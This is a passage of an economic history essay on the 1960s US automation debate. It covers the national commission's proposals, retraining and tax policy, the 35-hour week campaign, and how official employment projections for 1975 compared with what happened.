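| Keep total demand growing | Unemployment of 3.5 percent or less by the start of 1967 | Federal government, through tax cuts or spending |
| Create public service jobs | About 500,000 full-time jobs for an initial $2 billion | Mostly federal government |
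| Study a negative income tax | From $2 billion to over $20 billion a year, depending on the scheme | Federal government |
| Match workers and vacancies by computer | No total given | A public service or a joint public-private corporation |
| Make relocation aid permanent | No total given | Federal government |

The public service jobs were for people whom employers would not hire even in a boom. The commissioners wanted the government to be the employer of last resort, and they proposed a five-year programme that would grow with experience. They estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million people with fairly low skills. The opening sum works out at $4,000 a job. At that rate, employing all 5.3 million would have cost about $21 billion, so the opening sum was small compared with the possible need.

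A negative income tax pays people whose incomes are too low to owe any tax. Under the welfare rules of the time, a family could lose a dollar of benefit for every dollar it earned, and the commissioners thought reducing benefits more gradually would preserve the incentive to work. The cheapest version would have paid families 14 percent of their unused tax exemptions and deductions. A family with $3,000 in exemptions and deductions and an income of $1,000 would have had $2,000 unused and received $280. Closing half the gap between poor families' incomes and the poverty line would have cost between $5 billion and $8 billion a year.

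The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had wanted an income guarantee because it expected jobs to disappear, but the commissioners expected nearly everyone who could work to keep working. They wanted an income floor for families without a breadwinner and for people too old or ill to work, and they wrote that their concern was "economic progress, not fear of technological change". They recommended the floor in principle but asked Congress only to study the negative income tax.

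Under the job-matching plan, local centres would have fed details of vacancies and job seekers into regional and national files, which employers could have searched from their own terminals. The relocation aid would have extended an existing experiment that gave grants and loans to workers moving to jobs they had been promised. The commissioners suggested that a good programme might also pay for a visit to the new town, cover losses on the sale of a house and help with housing. Even so, they expected relocation to make only a marginal difference.

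The closest thing to a charge on machines came from the United Automobile Workers, Reuther's union. Firms already received a tax credit for new investment. The union proposed holding half of each firm's credit in a government trust fund, which would pay for retraining, moving costs or lost pension rights if the firm displaced workers. After five years the firm would get back whatever remained. A company with a $100,000 credit would have $50,000 at stake, and could recover all of it by reducing its workforce through attrition. The plan would have rewarded firms that introduced machines gradually. But the union did not want to discourage investment, so its plan allowed for a larger credit if investment suffered. The commissioners put the idea in a footnote and recommended further study.

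The commission's 14 members recommended assigning the costs of air pollution to its sources, but for job displacement they relied on public funds and private bargaining. They noted that the United States was the only industrial country where a large plant could close without notice, but they urged employers to give notice rather than asking for a law requiring it.

The commissioners wanted to help displaced workers out of fairness, but also because they saw "a public interest in reducing resistance to progress". People who expect another job or a decent income have less reason to oppose automation, so spending money on them might help it continue.

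### What the members could not agree on

Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Hoffman and Young, signed a comment regretting that the report lacked a "tone of urgency". They stressed that productivity was growing more than 50 percent faster than before the war and that the labour force was about to grow faster too. The productivity figure was right for the whole private economy, but outside farming, productivity growth had risen by only about a quarter. Their claim that the remaining obstacles were political was better supported. They thought the country could afford to provide jobs and incomes and lacked only the determination it showed in military emergencies.

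Sporn, joined by Haggerty, complained that the report included too little about the benefits of technology. He considered automation a continuation of 200 years of progress. But he too wanted vigorous programmes for displaced workers "without delay", partly to reduce resistance to change. The union leaders and the executives therefore disagreed about how alarming automation was, but not about whether to let it proceed.

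The commissioners did disagree about how much the government should direct the economy. The commission suggested a national body of private citizens to discuss the country's goals and monitor social change. The three union leaders, with Bell and Young, wanted to go further and set up national economic planning without compulsion, as some European countries had done. Sporn thought that even an official body to study goals would deny "the essence of a free society". Sporn and Haggerty also opposed turning the state employment services into a federal agency. Hayes, Reuther and Young wanted to require government contractors to list their vacancies in the computer matching system, while the main text relied on encouragement.

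Johnson had specially asked the commission to consider the right length of the working day, week, year and lifetime. After many hours of research and debate, the members could not agree on any meaningful recommendation about hours or overtime pay, and they unanimously decided not to publish their differences.

The 1962 advisory committee, which included future commission members Reuther and Watson, had already split over working hours, and its report gives some idea of the argument. The main text put full employment ahead of shorter hours but said that shorter hours might become necessary later. Five union leaders, including Reuther and George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, wanted a firmer statement. They said that unless unemployment fell substantially soon, the country would have to shorten working time through bargaining and by law.

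The commission's members found it harder to agree on shorter hours than on public jobs because employers would bear the cost if weekly wages stayed the same. Members could also disagree in good faith about whether shorter hours would create many jobs. They did endorse part-time work, longer vacations, sabbaticals and gradual retirement, all of which left the terms to individual employers and unions.

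### The commission of horses

In December 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised the commission's recommendations as imaginative but thought it had avoided the most important questions. The reviewer wrongly claimed that the report "meticulously avoids" the term "technological unemployment", which appears in the opening paragraph of the chapter on unemployment.

The reviewer also objected to the diagnosis because, if unemployment by definition means that demand has fallen behind the economy's capacity, more demand must always be the answer. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic, which cannot identify a cause. The commissioners also had evidence from the recovery that followed the tax cut, though they recognised that some of the extra demand came from the war in Vietnam.

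The criticism about wages and prices was stronger. When a government raises total demand, firms may produce more and hire people, or they may raise prices while unions win higher wages. In the second case, employment rises little. The Council of Economic Advisers had introduced guideposts for wages and prices in 1962, but many recent wage contracts had gone well beyond the 3.2 percent limit. The commissioners discussed inflation and called unemployment a costly way to fight it, but they did not say how else to restrain wages and prices. A panel of union leaders and company executives was perhaps the group least likely to agree on an alternative, and the reviewer suspected that the members had pursued agreement "no matter at what cost".

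The most memorable objection was a fable about horses. In 1910 the United States had about 20 million horses. Their numbers had been growing, and they were eating better and working shorter hours. The reviewer imagined a National (Horse) Commission in 1907 that projected these trends and recommended enough spending to keep every horse employed. Then the car, the truck and the tractor arrived. Farm output per horse rose sharply because so few horses were left, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs.

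The fable challenges the assumption that producing more always requires more workers. Under the commission's rule, machines that could do almost everything would make output per man-hour grow so fast that demand could never keep up. In 1966 productivity was growing by only around 3 percent a year, so the commissioners had the better case for the ten years that Congress had asked about. But their argument depends on people remaining the cheaper way to do many kinds of work, and evidence from the 1950s and 1960s could not show that they always would.

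The reviewer did not propose to stop the machines either. A horse that owned shares or land would have prospered long after draught animals were no longer needed, so the issue was how to divide income between workers and the owners of capital. The reviewer thought that a serious negative income tax could by itself offset any loss in labour's share. Unlike horses, people could also vote, and the reviewer expected the division of income in a rich democracy to depend more and more on votes.

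## What government did: tax cuts, retraining and proposals for an income floor

In March 1962 Congress agreed to pay for retraining workers whom machines had displaced. In July the Treasury shortened write-off periods for equipment by 30 to 40 percent, according to a chronology from the Institute for Policy Innovation. In October Congress also agreed to help firms buy machines, through a tax credit worth 7 percent of the price of new equipment, or 3 percent for public utilities. If the machines at the invented radio factory cost $500,000, the credit would have saved the owner $35,000. This policy went beyond the last step on the five-step scale of political limits, which is leaving the owner alone.

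The two laws did not conflict if unemployment came from weak demand, because a firm that buys equipment adds to demand. They also fit a longer pattern in American policy, which *From One Job to the Next* describes as "ameliorating the effects of change" more than altering the process of change.

### The retraining act of 1962

The retraining law grew out of a state programme. Pennsylvania had been training unemployed people since 1952, and 28,000 of them went through its courses in 1958. A supervisor in the state's vocational education programme suggested a national version to Senator Joseph Clark and drafted a bill for him. The idea appealed to both parties, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a 1974 history written for the Labor Department. Liberals saw a way to rescue people from unemployment, while conservatives hoped to shorten the unemployment rolls and enlarge the productive workforce. Many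 people also believed that jobs were going unfilled for lack of trained applicants.

In Kremen's account, most of the fighting was over who would run the classes. President Kennedy's version of the bill put the Labor Department in charge. The American Vocational Association, a lobby for vocational educators, wanted schools and federal education officials to keep control. It submitted 34 amendments, and a Senate subcommittee accepted 20. Some House Republicans feared that training allowances would lead to a federal takeover of unemployment insurance. The building trades unions worried about their apprenticeships. The AFL-CIO gave retraining a low priority and lobbied harder for measures to raise total demand.

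The Manpower Development and Training Act (MDTA) passed the Senate 60 to 31 and the House 354 to 62. The act, *Public Law 87-415* (1962), mentions the "prevention and amelioration of undesirable manpower effects from automation" only as a subject on which the Labor Secretary should promote information.

The programme started small, with 59,000 participants in 1963, 126,000 in 1964 and 296,000 in 1968. LaLonde (2003), in *Employment and Training Programs*, gives these figures and a six-year total of about 1.3 million. In 1964 the programme reached fewer than one in a hundred of the 14.1 million Americans who were out of work at some point that year.

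The early trainees were mostly the people Congress had intended to help. More than a third had been unemployed for over 26 weeks, and most of the allowances went to heads of households who had worked for at least three years. Men typically trained as machine shop workers, mechanics or welders, and women for clerical jobs. The allowances lasted up to 52 weeks at first, and Congress later extended them to 72 and then 104. In the mid-1960s the programme cost about $6,500 per participant in 1999 dollars.

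In 1966, with unemployment below 4 percent, Congress changed the purpose of the main federal programme for workers displaced by machines. It reserved 65 percent of the programme's resources for people "not ready for competitive employment", such as those with little schooling or work experience. The programme had focused on displaced workers for only about four years.

### What training did for earnings

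Comparing workers' earnings before and after retraining can overstate what the training added. Suppose an assembler earns $5,000 in 1961, loses the job and earns $2,000 in 1962, takes a course in 1963 and earns $4,500 in 1964. Earnings rose by $2,500 between 1962 and 1964, but if a similar assembler who took no course found another job and earned $4,300 in 1964, training added only $200.

Some early studies of the MDTA compared trainees' earnings before and after training. Bell, Orr and colleagues (1995), in *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past*, point out that this biased the results towards success, because people tend to enter training at a low point in their working lives. Other researchers compared trainees with similar workers who had not enrolled. This was better, but people who sign up for a course may be more determined or more desperate than those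 who don't, and earnings records can't show which. The surest remedy is to choose trainees from the applicants by lottery, but no training programme did that until after Congress replaced the MDTA in 1973.

The replacement was the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA), and estimates of its effects depended heavily on the method used. LaLonde describes six major evaluations that used essentially the same data on the same group of trainees. Their estimates of the yearly earnings gain for women ranged from almost nothing to $2,200. In an NBER paper, Orley Ashenfelter and David Card estimated the gain for adult men at about $300 a year, under one assumption about how people came to enrol, and found larger gains for women.

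LaLonde concludes from four decades of research that training consistently helped poor adults find work, generally failed to help poor young people, and had unclear results for displaced workers. He thinks the effects were small mainly because the spending was small. *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* (Mullin 2022) reports a later survey by Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith, who found that a programme begun in 1998 raised the earnings of adults in general but seemed to do displaced workers more harm than good. These findings don't settle whether the longer courses of the early 1960s worked, but they do show that training's weakest record among adults is with displaced workers, the group Congress passed the 1962 act to help.

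### The 1964 tax cut and the Vietnam War

In his *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* (1964), Johnson said that 4 million workers and 13 percent of industrial capacity were idle, and asked Congress for $11 billion in tax cuts. Congress passed them in February. EBSCO's *Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cuts Stimulate the U.S. Economy* gives the total as $11.6 billion, or nearly 2 percent of a national output of about $600 billion.

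The Council of Economic Advisers had arrived at the policy by estimating potential output, meaning what the country could produce with 4 percent unemployment. Actual output was about $30 billion lower. A tax cut of around $10 billion could fill a gap three times its size because one person's spending is another person's income. If people spend three quarters of every extra dollar, for example, they first spend $7.5 billion of the cut. The shopkeepers and workers who receive that money spend three quarters of it, or about $5.6 billion, and so on:

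7.5 + 5.6 + 4.2 + … = 7.5 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = $30 billion

The real economy is more complicated, since people also save, pay taxes and buy imports out of the new income, and firms may invest more when sales rise. In *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, Prachowny (2000) harshly criticises the Council's work and finds it virtually impossible to match its 1963 predictions with what happened, but he still concludes that the cut was very effective and eliminated the $30 billion gap. Coolidge Review's *Enduring Myths about the JFK Tax Cut* disputes the reason for the cut, arguing that the law's designers mainly wanted to give people, especially high earners, more incentive to work and take risks. On either account the government was trying to increase production, and neither aim gave it a reason to hold back machines.

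Economists have no agreed figure for how much of the fall in unemployment came from the tax cut and how much from the war. Unemployment was 5.4 percent when the cut took effect and 3.8 percent two years later. It was about 4.4 percent in July 1965, when Johnson announced a large increase in troops for Vietnam, so roughly three fifths of the fall came before the main build-up. Not all of that was due to the tax cut, because unemployment had been drifting down since 1961, and some of the later fall was probably a delayed effect of the cut. The war explains more of what happened after 1965. Prachowny describes three years of rising military spending and inflation, during which the government could not get a timely tax increase through Congress. One finally passed in 1968. A tax cut is an easy response to fear of machines because hardly anyone loses by it, but the same politicians find it much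 harder to reverse.

### The 35-hour week and dearer overtime

A shorter working week was harder to pass because employers would have borne the cost. Federal law required most employers to pay time and a half after 40 hours a week. The AFL-CIO's *Shorter* reproduces a resolution in which the federation asked Congress for a 7-hour day and a 35-hour week, and urged its unions to bargain for shorter hours with no loss of take-home pay.

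Under such a law, a 40-hour week at $2.50 an hour would have cost the employer $106.25 instead of $100, because the last five hours would have been overtime. If the worker instead worked 35 hours for the same $100, each hour would have cost 14 percent more. The unions hoped employers would hire other people to work the missing hours. In the invented town, where 950 of 1,000 workers have jobs, replacing all those hours would take 1,086 workers in total, more than the town has. Employers would have had to produce less, bid up wages or buy machines.

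Many union leaders had once shared these doubts. When New York electricians won a 25-hour week, most other union officials thought it unnecessary and possibly very inflationary, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Labor Convention* (1963). Two years later, at the AFL-CIO's November 1963 convention, George Meany called for a 35-hour week and higher hourly pay. According to the Crimson article, he also implicitly warned that unions would have to fight every attempt to install new equipment, or even these gains would become meaningless. This was much more hostile than what union leaders had told Congress in 1955, but it came in a speech, and the formal request to Congress concerned hours.

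In his *Remarks in New York City at the AFL-CIO Convention* (1963), Kennedy asked the delegates to support his own programme. According to Kerry, a Trotskyist writer, Kennedy had opposed cutting hours without cutting pay even before his election, and union leaders were too loyal to the Democrats to fight him over it. Johnson was just as firm, saying in his January 1964 message that a 35-hour week would raise costs, invite inflation, make American firms less competitive and "merely share instead of creating employment". The Miller Center's *Conversation with Arthur Goldberg, January 8, 1964* (1964) records Johnson discussing Meany's reaction by telephone the same day with Goldberg, Kennedy's first labour secretary.

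Johnson offered the unions a higher overtime rate instead. Each new hire brings costs for training, insurance and perhaps a pension, so it can be cheaper for an employer to keep existing workers late at time and a half. A higher overtime rate makes hiring more attractive. In January 1964 he proposed committees that would decide, industry by industry, where a higher rate would create jobs without raising costs too much. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Labor* (1965), he asked for double time on some overtime across the economy. He said the time had not come for a shorter legal week and passed that question to the automation commission, whose members could not agree on it.

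The draft bill that contained the double-time proposal would also have widened minimum-wage coverage. Time's *A Family Quarrel* reports that Johnson let Congress shelve the minimum-wage bill that year, which annoyed the unions. When Congress amended the law in 1966, it raised the minimum wage but kept the 40-hour week and time and a half for overtime.

The campaign was the closest organised labour came in these years to a national law against labour-saving, but it is hard to place on the scale. It resembles making the user pay, but the charge would have fallen on hours of work, so an almost fully automatic factory would have paid very little, far less than one full of workers.

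### Public jobs, an income floor and notice of closures

The commission's proposal for public service jobs came closest to being carried out in full, though several years late. Under CETA, from 1973, the federal government paid state and local governments to employ people who could not find other work. These jobs became the largest part of the programme. More than 700,000 people held them at the peak in 1978, compared with the 500,000 the commission had wanted to start with.

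It is less clear how many of these jobs were new. A city that was about to hire ten park keepers could hire them with federal money and spend its own money on something else, leaving total employment unchanged. Mullin reports that by the late 1970s some observers were so worried about this "fiscal substitution" that Congress tightened the rules. In 1982 a new law ended many of the public jobs and shifted the emphasis to training.

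The income floor got as far as trials and a bill. Bell and colleagues trace the use of experiments in American social policy to tests of a negative income tax that began in the late 1960s. Researchers randomly chose some low-income families to receive payments and compared them with similar families who did not. Husbands who received the payments cut their working hours by roughly 5 to 9 percent, and wives and single mothers cut theirs by more. Most people kept working, as the commission had expected, but critics could point to the lost hours. They could also cite an apparent rise in marital break-ups in the Seattle and Denver trial, though later researchers disputed that finding.

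Most of these results came too late for the main vote. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. The benefit would have fallen by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $720, so a family earning $2,720 would have received $600. The House passed the plan in 1970 and a revised version in 1971, but the Senate never passed it. Conservatives there thought it would discourage work, and some liberals thought $1,600 was far too little. In 1972 Congress settled for a guaranteed income for poor people who were old, blind or disabled.

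By then few people were defending the floor as an answer to automation. LaLonde notes that the number of families on welfare grew quickly in the 1960s even as unemployment fell, and that this alarmed Congress and led it to set up a programme in 1967 to move welfare recipients into jobs. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had wanted an income for people the economy no longer needed, but with unemployment low, the argument was about whether poor parents should work.

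Advance notice of plant closures took the longest to become law. The commission urged employers to give it voluntarily in 1966, but Congress didn't require it until 1988, when it made most firms with at least 100 full-time workers give 60 days' warning of a plant closure or mass layoff. The radio factory, which had 100 workers and laid off 50, would just have qualified. If its owner had given no warning, he would have owed the 50 workers up to about two months' pay. At the wages in the earlier example, that is about $40,000 in total, while the new machinery saved $250,000 a year. The law gave workers time to look for another job, but owners had almost no reason under it to keep the old machinery.

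| Measure | Outcome | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for equipment | Passed in 1962 | Beyond "leave alone": a subsidy |
| Retraining | Passed in 1962 | Leave alone |
| General tax cut | Passed in 1964 | Leave alone |
| 35-hour week | Never passed | Close to "make the user pay", but charged on labour |
| Double time for long overtime | Proposed in 1965, never passed | The same |
| Public service jobs | Large from the mid-1970s, cut in 1982 | Leave alone |
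| Income floor for families | Died in the Senate | Leave alone |
| Notice of closures and mass layoffs | Passed in 1988 | Attach conditions, mildly |

### Whether compensation or new jobs quieted the opposition

One explanation for the lack of limits is that the government won over opponents by promising displaced workers training, income and help finding jobs. The commissioners hoped such help would reduce resistance to new machines. A rival explanation is that people stopped worrying once jobs became plentiful, before most of the help arrived.

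The dates favour the rival explanation. Congress passed the retraining act in March 1962, and over the next 20 months, with unemployment still near 5.5 percent, union leaders became more hostile to automation and began to support the 35-hour week. If retraining had been enough to satisfy them, they should have become less hostile. The public jobs came a decade after the scare, and the income floor for families never came. Unemployment insurance existed throughout and must have made layoffs easier to bear. But workers already had it in 1961, when the alarm was at its height, so it can't explain why the alarm later faded.

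People out of work for a long time probably had the strongest grievance, and their share of the unemployed fell before the retraining programme had done much. According to figures in Johnson's 1965 message, people unemployed for 26 weeks or more made up 29 percent of those drawing unemployment insurance in 1961 and about 20 percent in 1962. The share was still about 20 percent in 1964, so the improvement had stalled by the time Congress passed the tax cut.

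Compensation may have helped politicians more than workers. Kremen calls unemployment the chief issue of the 1958 election, in which the Democrats gained 12 seats in the Senate and 49 in the House, so members of Congress had good reason to show they were acting. Gordon Lafer, a critic of job training whom Mullin interviewed, thinks the programmes exist largely for this purpose, since they let politicians claim to be acting without spending much. A retraining law that passed the House by 354 to 62 may well have made it easier for members to avoid harder questions about working hours or machines.

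It is also hard to tell from this evidence what generous compensation would have done, because nobody tried it. A programme that reached 59,000 people in its first full year could hardly have changed the public mood when about 4 million people were unemployed. The fall in unemployment was also partly the result of government policy, so the government could do more than either help workers directly or wait for the economy to improve. By early 1966, with jobs plentiful, union leaders were quarrelling with Johnson again. Time lists their grievances as his limits on wage increases, the shelved bill, and a proposed minimum wage of $1.60 an hour when they had asked for $1.75.

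## How the forecasts of the 1960s compare with what happened

Unemployment was low in 1966, but a boom can hide a problem for a few years, so this did not settle the argument about automation. The next two decades provide a longer test of the forecasts, because Norbert Wiener, Donald Michael and Ben Seligman had all predicted results by 1984 at the latest, and the national commission had published detailed projections for 1975.

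A forecast of job loss can be wrong about the amount, the timing or the people affected. Suppose somebody in 1962 predicts that a radio factory will replace 50 of its 100 workers with machines by 1965, starting with the oldest. If the factory replaces only ten, the forecast was wrong about the amount. If it replaces 50 but does so in 1985, the forecast was wrong about the timing. If the owner keeps the older workers and stops hiring school-leavers, the forecast was wrong about who would be affected. Any of these errors can make a law based on the forecast ineffective, because help does little good if it comes in the wrong decade or goes to the wrong workers.

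### The projections for 1975

The commission asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) how many workers each industry and occupation would need in 1975. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) describes the method. The analysts projected the labour force and subtracted an assumed number of unemployed people to get total employment. They then estimated how many workers each industry would need and multiplied that number by the share of the industry's workers in each occupation. If they expected an industry to have 1 million workers and one in five to be a clerk, they projected a need for 200,000 clerks.

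The commission had told the analysts to assume that the government would keep demand growing, so they assumed that nearly everyone who wanted work would have it. The total of 88.7 million jobs reflected that assumption and was not a finding about machines. The actual forecast was in the figures for industries and occupations.

The table compares the projections with official figures. The payroll figures for later years come from the *Economic Report of the President* (2002), and the others come from the Bureau's household survey. Because 1975 was a recession year, the table also includes 1973 and 1979.

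| Millions, except the rate | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | 1973 | 1975 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 70.4 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 98.8 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2 percent | 3 percent | 4.9 percent | 8.5 percent | 5.8 percent |
| Nonfarm payroll jobs | 58.2 | 75.9 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 89.8 |
| Manufacturing | 17.3 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Government | 9.6 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 15.9 |
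| Wholesale and retail trade | 12.1 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Services | 8.6 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 17.1 |
| Clerical workers | 10.7 | 14.6 | 15.0 (in 1974) | 15.1 | 15.6 (in 1976) |

(The Bureau first put employment in 1975 at 84.8 million and later revised it upward. The clerical figures are the unrevised ones.)

The Bureau's worst error was its forecast of the unemployment rate. The severe recession that followed the steep rise in oil prices at the end of 1973 explains only part of the error, since the rate was already 4.9 percent in 1973, a boom year. The labour force was also bigger than the Bureau expected. Its forecast of 88.7 million people employed and 3 percent unemployment implies a labour force of about 91.4 million, and the actual figure was about 93.8 million. There were 7.9 million unemployed people instead of 2.7 million, and a little under half of the difference came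 from the extra people looking for work, most of whom were women. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, found that all four of the Bureau's projections for 1980 were too low, mainly because the analysts had underestimated how many women would want jobs.

In 1975, about 2.9 million fewer people were working than the Bureau had projected, even though there were a million more nonfarm payroll jobs than projected. The shortfall was among workers outside those payrolls, mostly farmers, the self-employed and household servants. The projections implied 12.8 million of them, but there were only about 8.9 million. Farm work had shrunk faster than expected. Some of the gap also comes from how workers were counted, because the household survey stopped including 14- and 15-year-olds in 1967 and counts a person with two jobs only once.

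The recession can explain the entire shortfall in manufacturing jobs. Factories employed more people in 1973 than the Bureau had projected for 1975, then cut 1.8 million jobs in two years and added 2.7 million in the next four. The projection for government employment was almost exactly right, although the federal government employed somewhat more people than projected and states and cities somewhat fewer. Services had 13 percent more jobs than projected, and clerical employment was also higher than expected, despite the recession. The analysts had expected mining employment to fall slightly, but it rose by almost a fifth between 1964 and 1975, probably because energy prices rose.

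The projections were much less reliable for single occupations. Rosenthal reports on a closely related set for 1960 to 1975, in which evaluators could compare the projections for 76 occupations with what happened. The average error was about 21 percent, and the Bureau got the direction of change right for 64 of the 76.

The alarmed writers were badly wrong about how many jobs would be lost. The country had almost 19 million more payroll jobs in 1975 than in 1964, and many of the new ones were in offices, shops and services, where Michael had expected computers to reduce staff. The commission was close on the number of jobs but far too confident about unemployment. One of its members, the sociologist Daniel Bell, declared that full employment was "no problem, without war" for a government willing to use its fiscal powers, as The American Interest recalled in a 2020 essay on the automation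 debate. In 1975 prices were rising by about 9 percent a year while 8.5 percent of the labour force was out of work, and a big increase in demand would have risked still faster inflation. The reviewer had identified this weakness in 1966, when he or she complained that the commission offered no way to restrain wages and prices.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress wrote that if unemployment crept upward, it would be "the fault of public policy, not the fault of technological change". That is a reasonable view of the 1950s, but as a forecast it is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone could blame any amount of unemployment on the government. Productivity growth is a better test of whether machines were responsible. Output per man-hour grew unusually slowly in the 1970s, as it had in the late 1950s, so machines are an unlikely cause of the unemployment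 in either period.

### How slowly the machines arrived

The commission had some evidence about timing that the alarmed writers lacked. Among the 20 innovations Frank Lynn studied, the average time from discovery to market was much shorter after 1945 than in earlier periods.

| Period | Discovery to commercial promise | Development for the market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885 to 1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
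| 1920 to 1944 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945 to 1964 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

Consumer products took an average of 20 years and industrial products 34. Federally funded innovations took 19 years, compared with 31 for those funded by private industry. Lynn studied only 20 inventions across three periods, so choosing a few different ones could have changed the averages considerably. All 20 had begun commercial development by 1950, so the last row covers very little of the computer age. Still, the acceleration is large and supports the alarmed writers' feeling that change was speeding up.

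The 12 innovations Edwin Mansfield studied included the diesel locomotive, the continuous mining machine and the high-speed bottle filler. They took about 14 years on average from invention to first use, close to Lynn's postwar figure, and then another one to 15 years to reach half the firms in an industry. Mansfield found only a slight and unclear tendency for newer innovations to spread faster. His data probably make diffusion look quicker than it was, because he studied major firms and treated each as an adopter from its first purchase. For example, a railroad with one diesel and 500 steam engines counted as an adopter of the diesel.

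Together, the two studies suggest how long a forecaster should have allowed for a discovery to come into wide use. A machine based on a 1962 discovery would reach the market around 1976, and half the firms in an industry might not have one until as late as 1991. Michael had expected that by about 1982 machines would be doing most of the routine tasks they were capable of. That was possible for machines already on sale in 1962, but he also expected original thought from machines that nobody had yet invented. The commissioners sensibly concluded that any discovery likely to matter much by 1975 was already in commercial development, where they could look for it. This method works for forecasts ten years ahead but is of little use for forecasts 40 years ahead.

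Computers and robots were rare. The American Interest puts the number of computers in the country at about 16,000 in the mid-1960s, and says that 16 of the 36 large industries surveyed for the commission were unlikely to see any automation within ten years. An early industrial robot, the Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors factory near Trenton, New Jersey, where it picked up red-hot door handles and dropped them into cooling liquid. The workers were glad to be rid of the job. Robots still stayed out of most factories, without any law or strike, because they were expensive and unproven and manufacturers could easily hire people.

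The office machines did eventually come, and by the mid-1980s the Bureau was projecting slow growth in clerical jobs because of computerised equipment. *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections* (Veneri, 1997) found that this was right for many clerical occupations, although several large ones grew faster than projected. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri) reports that employers reduced their use of typists by more than the Bureau had projected. Even so, clerical employment as a whole rose by 21 percent between 1984 and 1995, almost exactly as fast as total employment.

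Neither camp foresaw that productivity growth would slow. After three years in which output per man-hour rose by more than 3.5 percent a year, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution told President Johnson to expect even faster growth. The commission expected about 2.8 percent a year for the next decade, with perhaps "some moderate acceleration" later. Growth has generally been 2 percent a year or less since the 1960s, according to The American Interest, and was nearer 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1995. Economists still disagree about the reasons.

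Small differences in the rate of productivity growth produce large differences in output over a working lifetime. If an hour of work produced $10 worth of goods in 1964, it would have produced about $36 worth by 2000 at 3.6 percent annual growth, the rate Seligman used. It would have produced about $27 worth at 2.8 percent and $20 worth at 2 percent. The commission was therefore less wrong about timing than its critics, but both overestimated what the machines would do, whether they feared or welcomed them.

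### Why total employment kept growing

Slower productivity growth is one reason jobs did not run out. At Seligman's rate, the goods and services Americans produced in 2000 would have taken little more than half as many hours of work as at 2 percent. This comparison exaggerates the effect, since a country that productive would also have been richer and bought more. But slower growth did mean that the economy never faced the surge in output the alarmed writers described.

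People also kept finding things to buy. Between 1964 and 2000 the number of nonfarm payroll jobs rose from 58 million to 132 million. Services such as health care, hotels and business services added 32 million jobs, trade added 18 million and government added 11 million, while manufacturing added barely 1 million. Robert Heilbroner had thought there was a ceiling on demand for marketable goods and services. He was arguably close to right about factory goods, at least as far as jobs were concerned, but wrong about everything else. His harder question, whether families would run out of wants if they became enormously rich, is still open because they never became that rich. Average family income in 2000 was less than half what Herbert Simon had predicted.

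A third reason is that a machine seldom does a whole job. David Autor, an economist at MIT, has argued that people notice the tasks a machine takes over more readily than the work it makes more valuable. If a machine counts the money, a bank can open another branch more cheaply and the teller can spend more time with customers. In the 1960s and 1970s forecasters expected a "cashless society" with little need for cashiers or tellers. Yet Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that both occupations had gained many more jobs by 1980 than the Bureau had projected. Automating part of an occupation is therefore compatible with rapid growth in it, although the machines didn't necessarily create these jobs, because Americans were also opening more bank accounts and shopping more.

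Government policy helped too. The tax cut and war spending of the 1960s raised demand, and public employers hired millions of people. But policy alone did not prevent the predicted disaster. The number of payroll jobs rose by 19 million between 1970 and 1979, even though policy was much less successful in that decade and unemployment averaged over 6 percent.

Unemployment figures leave out people who have given up looking for work, so they probably missed some of the job loss that the alarmed writers predicted. Fullerton notes that the Bureau's projections for 1970 and 1975 overestimated the number of men in the labour force and underestimated the number of women. Some of the missing men had retired early or were in college, while others had probably stopped looking because there was no work for them nearby. But more women entered the labour force than men left it, and the share of adults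 working or looking for work was about five percentage points higher in 2020 than at mid-century.

The leisure promised in the 1960s mostly went to old people. The American Interest points out that the average workweek has hardly changed in 50 years, but that a man retiring at 65 in 1960 could expect to live 13 more years, while most men now retire before 65 and can expect to draw a pension for 18 years after that age. A shorter working life reduces the supply of labour just as a shorter week does. Almost nobody in the 1960s debate discussed this, although the growing number of old people was one of the easier things to predict.

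### The people who did lose

The alarmed writers were more accurate about which workers would lose jobs, most clearly in farming. The Bureau expected the number of farmers and farm workers to fall from 4.4 million in 1964 to 3.5 million in 1975, but it fell to about 2.9 million. In the related projections that Rosenthal examined, farming had the largest percentage error of any major group.

The Bureau made this kind of mistake repeatedly. It got the direction of change between 1960 and 1975 wrong for 12 occupations, and 11 of them shrank when it had expected them to grow. It projected that the number of telephone operators would rise 27 percent to 452,000, but by 1975 the number had fallen slightly to 344,000 as automatic exchanges took over the work. In the projections for 1984 to 1995, 80 of the 96 errors in direction were declines that the Bureau had not foreseen. Rosenthal thought there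 had been "a reluctance to project employment declines". An official forecast can thus be nearly right about total employment but miss many of the workers who are about to be displaced, and they are the ones with a reason to ask for a limit.

Writers who pointed to the coalfields were right about the harm, but coal had already suffered most of its job losses by the time the alarm peaked. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope with it". Employment in mining as a whole rose in the 1970s, then fell from 1.1 million in 1981 to about 540,000 in 2000.

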